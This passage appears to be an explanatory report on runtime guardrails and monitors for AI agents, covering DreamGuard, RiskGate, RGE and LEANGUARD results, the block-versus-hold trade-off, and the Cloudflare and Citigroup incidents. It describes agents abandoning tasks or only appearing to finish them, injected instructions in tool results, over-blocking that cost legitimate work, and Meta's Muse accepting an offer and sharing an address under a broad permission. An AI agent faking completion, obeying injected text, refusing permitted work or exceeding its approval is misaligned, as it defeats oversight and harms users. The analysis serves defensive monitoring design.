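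*DreamGuard*, the classifier by Lin and colleagues, predicts an internal summary of the run after the proposed action, then computes two scores, one for whether the action is itself dangerous and one for whether the run is heading towards danger. It blocks the action if the first score is high. It also averages the second score over recent steps, and holds the action if the combined evidence is strong enough. This can catch an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and then creates a public link, even though each step looks routine.

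On the benchmark that supplied its training data, *DreamGuard* intervened before the first dangerous step in 96.3% of dangerous runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. On a benchmark of data leaks and unauthorised access, it did so in only 34.8%. In a live test with an agent running GPT-5.1, it had a safety rate of 72.9% and a utility rate of 90.4%, the best combination among the guardrails compared.

### Drift

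A monitor can also compare an agent's recent behaviour with its normal behaviour. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a system called RiskGate that does this with a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(k) × log₂(p(k) / q(k))

Here p(k) is the recent share of outcome k, and q(k) is its usual share. D is zero when p and q match and grows as they differ more. RiskGate computes D separately for transaction outcomes and for the agent's tool calls. It also checks for suspicious sequences, such as five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination. Marín and Chaudhary leave measuring its effectiveness to a later study.

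Suppose 80% of the purchasing agent's orders are normally small and 20% are large, and the monitor looks at the last 300 orders, the window that RiskGate uses for transactions. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the alarm threshold is about 0.019. Replacing one small order with a large one raises D by only about 0.00005, and it takes about 20 extra large orders to trigger the alarm. If the jammed scale causes the agent to buy 280 units each time instead of 20, each order costs $6,500 too much, and the company has overspent by about $130,000 when the alarm goes off.

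A drift monitor is therefore nearly useless against a single wrong reading but could catch a fault that persists. It compares the agent's behaviour with its own past behaviour, so it doesn't need the current stock count to be right. The comparison works only if the reference data predate the fault. If the scale was already jammed when the company recorded the agent's usual behaviour, large orders will look normal.

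An agent can also drift by gradually leaving the task it was given. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a monitor called RGE that scores each step on whether the agent is still within its role, still pursuing the user's goal, and still relying on evidence it has. A language model interprets each step, and fixed formulas add up the deviations, so a reviewer can trace what caused an alarm.

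The researchers tested RGE on 248 runs that involved operating a computer, reading company filings and querying hospital records. With the two larger of three language models, its F1 score for detecting runs that left the task partway through was above 93% on each benchmark. F1 combines the share of bad runs that the monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. At least 95.8% of ordinary runs raised no alarm.

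RGE did much worse, with a median F1 of 18.2%, on runs that appeared consistent but left required work undone or continued after the task was finished. The best results came from computer tasks, where the screen usually shows whether a job is complete. In the other two fields, the monitor mostly had to rely on the agent's own reasoning and the evidence it cited. He and colleagues conclude that adjusting the threshold "cannot create evidence the environment does not expose".

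### Whether the monitors have faced wrong readings

None of these results measures how well a monitor handles a complete, plausible and false reading.

| Monitor | Problems in its published tests | Nearest thing to a corrupted reading |
|---|---|---|
| Checks by Naik and colleagues | Errors, excess data, several matches, injected instructions, partial data | Results with missing fields or records |
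| *ProbGuard*, by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues | Traffic violations, collisions, household hazards | None reported |
| *DreamGuard*, by Lin and colleagues | Attacks, data leaks, risk that builds up over several steps | Attackers' instructions in tool results |
| RiskGate, by Marín and Chaudhary | No measurements yet | None |
| RGE, by He and colleagues | Runs that leave the task or only appear to complete it | None; the method assumes clean observations |

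RGE requires "clean action–observation prefixes", meaning an accurate record of what the agent did and observed. He and colleagues say that erroneous, delayed and incomplete observations would need an additional layer, which they leave to future work. *ProbGuard* has a similar dependence in its driving tests, where it takes the car's speed, the distance to other vehicles and the colour of the traffic light from the car's own perception software. If that software reports a red light as green, the monitor calculates the risk as if the light were green.

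Naik and colleagues' tests with partial data come closest to the case of a false count. In one example, a customer asks for all recent orders, and the tool returns three of them along with a summary that gives the total as five. The agent should report the mismatch. This usefully tests whether an agent notices a contradiction in the tool's output, but a false count of 220 may come with no contradiction.

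### Why a shared transcript means a shared error

There is a simple reason to expect poor results when a monitor reads only the agent's transcript. Imagine two warehouses. The shelf in warehouse A really holds 220 units, and the shelf in warehouse B holds 480 but has a jammed scale. Both agents receive the same instruction, get the same count, reason in the same way and propose the same order for 280 units. Call the transcripts T_A and T_B. Since

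T_A = T_B, it follows that G(T_A) = G(T_B)

for any guardrail G whose verdict depends on the transcript alone. It must either hold the correct order along with the wrong one or allow both. If its verdicts are partly random, it will hold both kinds equally often. A more capable model or better training can't change this, because the transcript doesn't contain the information that separates the two cases.

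Monitors that look for bad intent also have nothing to detect when an agent is honestly misled. The agent follows the instruction, uses an approved tool and gives a sensible reason for the order. Even RGE's evidence score would probably be favourable, since it measures whether an action fits what the agent has observed, and an order for 280 units fits a count of 220 exactly.

Many transcripts contain some trace of the error, such as an old date, a delivery note or a doubt in the agent's reasoning. A monitor that specifically checks whether the count fits the other evidence might catch what the agent missed while handling the order. The benefit comes from the narrower check, and a company would have to test it on planted errors of this kind.

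Gurram's experiments with altered tool calls offer some indirect evidence about language models as judges. A program that compared the answers with the true data found that the alterations had raised the error rate by 22.0 points. A panel of language models without the correct answers found a rise of only 2.5 points. The panel graded finished runs, whereas a guardrail has to judge actions in advance, so the figures may not carry over directly. But both face the same difficulty, because a fluent answer based on the wrong data looks much like a correct one.

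A monitor also helps less when it misses the same faults as the agent. Kraishan's agents missed about 41% of quiet faults. If a monitor missed the same proportion independently, the two together would miss only about 17%. Suppose instead that 30 of every 100 faults leave no trace in the transcript, and that the agent misses those 30 plus 11 of the other 70. A monitor with the same ability also misses all 30. Even if its other misses are independent of the agent's, the two together will miss about 32 of every 100 faults.

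Giving the monitor its own data source would help more. If checking delivery and sales records catches nine in ten of the faults that leave no trace, the combined miss rate falls from 32% to about 5%. The monitor has to fetch those records itself, because a summary from the agent could repeat the agent's mistake.

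## Blocking, holding and asking a person

Suppose a guardrail compares the scale's count of 220 units with delivery and sales records that imply 480. At least one figure is wrong, and the guardrail has to handle the agent's pending order for 280 units before anyone has established how many are on the shelf.

### Four ways to respond

Besides blocking or holding the order, the guardrail can replace it with a safe default action that people chose in advance because it does little harm whichever reading is right. It can also ask a person, and usually holds the order until that person answers.

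| Response | Result for the order of 280 units | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The order never goes out | More evidence wouldn't change the answer, as with a banned supplier |
| Hold | The order waits for a new count of the shelf | The order can wait, and a better reading is available |
| Safe default | A smaller order goes out now | Waiting also does harm |
| Ask a person | A manager approves or refuses the order | The manager has information or authority that the software lacks |

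The choice depends on whether the company can undo the action and on what it loses by not acting. If p is the chance that the order is wrong, then

expected cost of allowing = p × cost of a wrong order

expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × cost of missing a correct order

Suppose p is 50% and blocking a correct order would lose the company $3,000 in sales. The expected cost of blocking is then $1,500. A wrong order leaves the company with 260 surplus units, worth $6,500. If the supplier takes returns for a 10% fee, the mistake costs $650, so allowing the order has an expected cost of only $325. If the parts are custom-made and nobody else wants them, the mistake costs the full $6,500, so allowing the order has an expected cost of $3,250 and blocking is cheaper.

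Holding the order avoids this gamble if a new count arrives in time. In the worst case the shelf holds 220 units, which last five and a half days at sales of 40 a day. If the supplier delivers in two days, the order can wait for up to three and a half. The company should set that deadline when the hold begins, and choose a default action in case no count arrives by then. The default could be to order 80 units, which is two days' sales. These would arrive just as the shelf empties if the scale was right. If the records were right instead, the company has bought $2,000 of parts a little early.

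Designers can also make actions easier to undo. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes rules for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. The rules stop an agent from deleting a running program or cutting it to zero copies. The refusal includes an instruction to submit a proposed change instead, which people can review and later roll back. The paper reports no measurements of how well this works. When its readings are in doubt, a purchasing agent could follow the same principle by using only suppliers that allow cancellation.

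### Whether to block whenever in doubt

A common argument holds that a guardrail in doubt should always block:

1. A wrong action can do serious harm.
2. An action that never happens does no harm.
3. A guardrail that can't tell whether an action is wrong should therefore block it.

The second premise holds only if doing nothing is safe. Nobody would have lost anything if the Lobstar Wilde agent had kept its tokens, but doing nothing is unsafe for an agent that reorders medicine for a hospital, and it was unsafe in November 2025 for Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites.

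*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the outage to a file that lists the traits a machine-learning model uses to tell bots from people. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes. That morning, engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query began to return duplicate rows. The software that read the file had a hard limit of 200 traits, well above the 60 or so in use. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed. Visitors to many websites got error pages, and most traffic took about three hours to return to normal.

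The limit detected a bad file, but the software then crashed because it didn't handle the error, and the crash caused the harm. The effect on visitors was the same as if someone had decided to block the traffic.

Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers whose rules used the score to block bots therefore turned away many real people, while those whose rules didn't use it noticed no problem. This failure resembles that of the agent that reads an empty stock field as zero and orders 500 units.

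According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan to prevent such outages, the safe default would have been for the software to fall back on settings that engineers had already validated and let the traffic through. At worst, bot detection would have lost its most recent adjustments. A follow-up, *Code Orange* (2026), reports that the company had finished the work by May 2026.

Engineers ended the outage in a similar way, by stopping the system from producing new files and installing an old one they knew was good. The flight computers on Qantas Flight 72 also fell back on a remembered value, but returned to the faulty source after 1.2 seconds. The method also requires a fact that changes slowly. A list of bot traits is still useful after a few hours, but last month's stock count is not.

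Letting everything through would have been a bad default for Cloudflare's Access service, which checks who may open a customer's applications, because it would have let strangers in. Instead, most new logins failed during the outage, and Prince reports that none of the people affected reached the application they wanted.

Attackers make it harder to choose what a guardrail should do when its sources conflict. A forger can create a conflict to get an order through if the guardrail allows orders, or to stop the company from buying anything if it blocks them. A small default order limits both kinds of damage, but a forger who can trigger it repeatedly may still do harm, so default orders should count towards a budget.

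### What caution costs

A guardrail that often blocks actions can prevent more useful work than harm. Sankar and colleagues tested *LEANGUARD* on DTap, a benchmark in which attackers try to misdirect agents in simulated workplaces. They gave the agents permission to read records but not change anything.

| Outcome | Without the guardrail | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
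| Attacks through material the agent read that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

Most of the lost work resulted from the permissions the researchers had chosen. Agents solved 1,918 legitimate cases without the guardrail and failed them with it. The researchers classified these cases by the guardrail's first intervention:

- In 992 medical cases, the guardrail refused to register the patient, which made the rest of the task impossible.
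- In 810 cases, the agent needed to change something and had no permission or approval to do so.
- In 103 cases, a check refused the call because it lacked information or couldn't work out what the call would do.
- In 13 cases, the guardrail never intervened, so the two runs differed by chance.

Outside medicine, missing permissions account for 87% of the losses. Only the 103 cases, about 5% of the total, were caused by a guardrail blocking an action because of uncertainty. That number could have been higher if the agents had had permission to make changes, since such a guardrail might then have blocked some of them later.

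The telecom results support this reading. Those tasks rarely required changes, and agents completed 75.3% of them with the guardrail and 75.1% without it. The success rate of direct attacks still fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In fields where most tasks do require changes, part of the protection comes from the same restriction that causes the lost work, so a company that let its agents make changes should expect less protection and less lost work.

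The guardrail reduced task completion much less in the customer-service tests, where agents could make changes. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a guardrail and 68.9% when it reported only that a call had not run. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation, they completed 70.9%, which is not clearly different from the rate without a guardrail. With the rule and hint, agents met the missing requirement and got the action through 48 times, compared with 34 times without them, so a block that explains what is missing works much like a hold.

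Sankar and colleagues also wrote a program that looks for a way to correct a refused call. The guardrail had refused 252 calls because of a wrong value, such as the wrong payment method for a refund. For 88 of these, the program found a similar call that the rules allow, typically within milliseconds. They ran it only on recorded calls, so its effect on live agents is unknown.

Such a repair makes a call permissible but not necessarily correct. Suppose the purchasing agent misreads 220 units as 22 and proposes an order for $11,950. Cutting the order to $10,000 would satisfy the limit, but the company would still buy 400 units instead of 280, and no manager would see the order.

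False alarms are another drawback. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* tests an automatic system that checks completed runs for promises the agent broke to its user. It raised a false alarm in 20 of 298 runs without a violation (6.7%), or 22 (7.4%) in a version where some agents recorded more information. A guardrail that used these checks during a run would have interrupted legitimate work at about that rate.

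Fifteen of the 22 false alarms arose because the relevant information existed only in ordinary language. In one case, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address in the request. The check flagged the email because the address was missing from its list of approved recipients. The other seven false alarms came from ambiguous rules.

The checks caught 79.8% of the runs that contained a violation and falsely flagged 7.4% of the runs without one. Suppose one run in 50 contains a violation, which is about the share of unguarded customer-service runs in which agents made a forbidden call. Over 1,000 runs, the checks would flag 16 of the 20 bad runs and about 72 good ones. Because violations are so rare, more than four in five alarms would be false, and a person who reviewed them all could easily get used to dismissing them.

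### Citigroup's $444 billion order

In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London dismissed hundreds of warnings at once, all about a real error. No AI agent was involved, but two British regulators described in detail how each limit and warning performed.

A trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar amount, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). One unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

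The trader then checked the order's value on the screen. The software should have multiplied the number of units by the previous day's closing price, but the price feed was down, so it used −1 as the price. The screen showed −58,000,000, which matched what the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one. The missing price had made the original typing error look correct.

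The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader can't override, from soft blocks, which a trader can. In the case it describes, a trader's order set off 711 warnings of both kinds in a window that displayed 18 at a time. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down. A warning about the order's total value was at the bottom of the list, but it gave no amount because the price data was missing. A final window showed the $196 billion that remained after the hard blocks, and the trader clicked "OK".

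| Stage | Stopped | Still able to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Order as entered | Nothing | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on orders for single stocks | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Trading system rejects seven orders | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Trading system suspends 242 orders during trading | $163 billion | About $25 billion |

The trading system was set to spread the sales over the day, which limited the damage. It had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order, 14 minutes after the warnings appeared. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the regulators fined it about £61.6 million in total.

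The main hard block allowed up to $2 billion per stock, so a huge order could get through in pieces. An authority limit without a budget has the same gap. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit of $4 billion on the total, but London had only a soft limit of $100 million. The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the total would have cancelled the whole order.

The people who monitored trading didn't stop it either. The team responsible was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were phoning other desks and checking the news to find out why the market had fallen. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

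The PRA reports that the trader found the error after opening a separate risk system to check a colleague's entry. The trader expected the system to show that the bank had a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain from rising share prices. Instead it showed an $800 million position that would gain from falling prices, and the position was growing fast.

### What makes an approval informative

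An approval is evidence that an order is right only if the person is more likely to approve correct orders than wrong ones. Suppose one held order in ten is wrong. If the manager approves a share c of the correct orders and a share w of the wrong ones, then

share of approved orders that are wrong = 0.1w / (0.1w + 0.9c)

A manager who sees only the agent's count of 220 cannot tell a correct order from a wrong one. If the manager approves 95% of both correct and wrong orders (c = w = 95%), one approved order in ten is still wrong, so the approvals take time without lowering the error rate. If the request also includes the 480 from the delivery records, the manager might approve only 10% of the wrong orders, which would leave about 1.2% of approved orders wrong. Like a monitor, the approval software has to fetch the delivery figure itself.

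A preview of the order's effect also helps. The request could state that the order would bring the stock to 500 units by the scale's count, or to 760 by the records, against a target of 500. Showing the target matters because Citigroup's final window also showed the order's effect, and the trader still accepted it. Citigroup's software could instead have asked for both the dollar amount and the number of units and checked that they matched. At the correct price, $58 million comes to about 7,550 units, so an entry of 58 million units would have stood out. Without a price, the software couldn't have compared the two and should have held the order.

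A reviewer also needs to know which actions belong together. The PRA describes an earlier Citigroup incident, in May 2018, in which a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank. Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number of shares at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff didn't notice the rejected sale until afterwards, but they split the rejected purchase in two and got an order for 2 million shares through before the market closed. The one-sided purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Citigroup's monitoring software neither linked the two orders nor put the largest alerts first. The exchange was right to block each order, but releasing one without the other caused the loss.

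An approval can also be too broad. According to Mint, the technology reviewer Matt Robb reported in September 2026 that Meta's agent Muse had accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and given the buyer his pickup address. Robb later realised he had chosen "Always" when the agent asked for permission, assuming it would still check with him before accepting an offer. Meta maintained that Muse had not breached its privacy controls, but said it would make the prompt clearer. A guardrail can't use a standing permission to judge whether a later reading is right, because the user grants the permission before the agent takes that reading.

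Sankar and colleagues tie each confirmation to one exact action, the version of the records behind it, and the details the user saw. The confirmation works only once, and under the DTap rules it expires after ten minutes. If the stock record changes before then, the version no longer matches and the confirmation is void. Some DTap actions also need a separate review of their content. The researchers point out that this review proves only that someone approved the content, which may still be wrong.

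The person also has to be able to answer. When the Citigroup team that sent the late email got no reply, it waited four hours before following up. During Cloudflare's outage, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page depended on a service that had failed. Cloudflare acknowledges that its own security controls also kept some staff from the tools they needed for the repair. If an approval screen runs on the same database as the stock count, both could fail together, and the held order would then go out at its deadline as the default 80 units.
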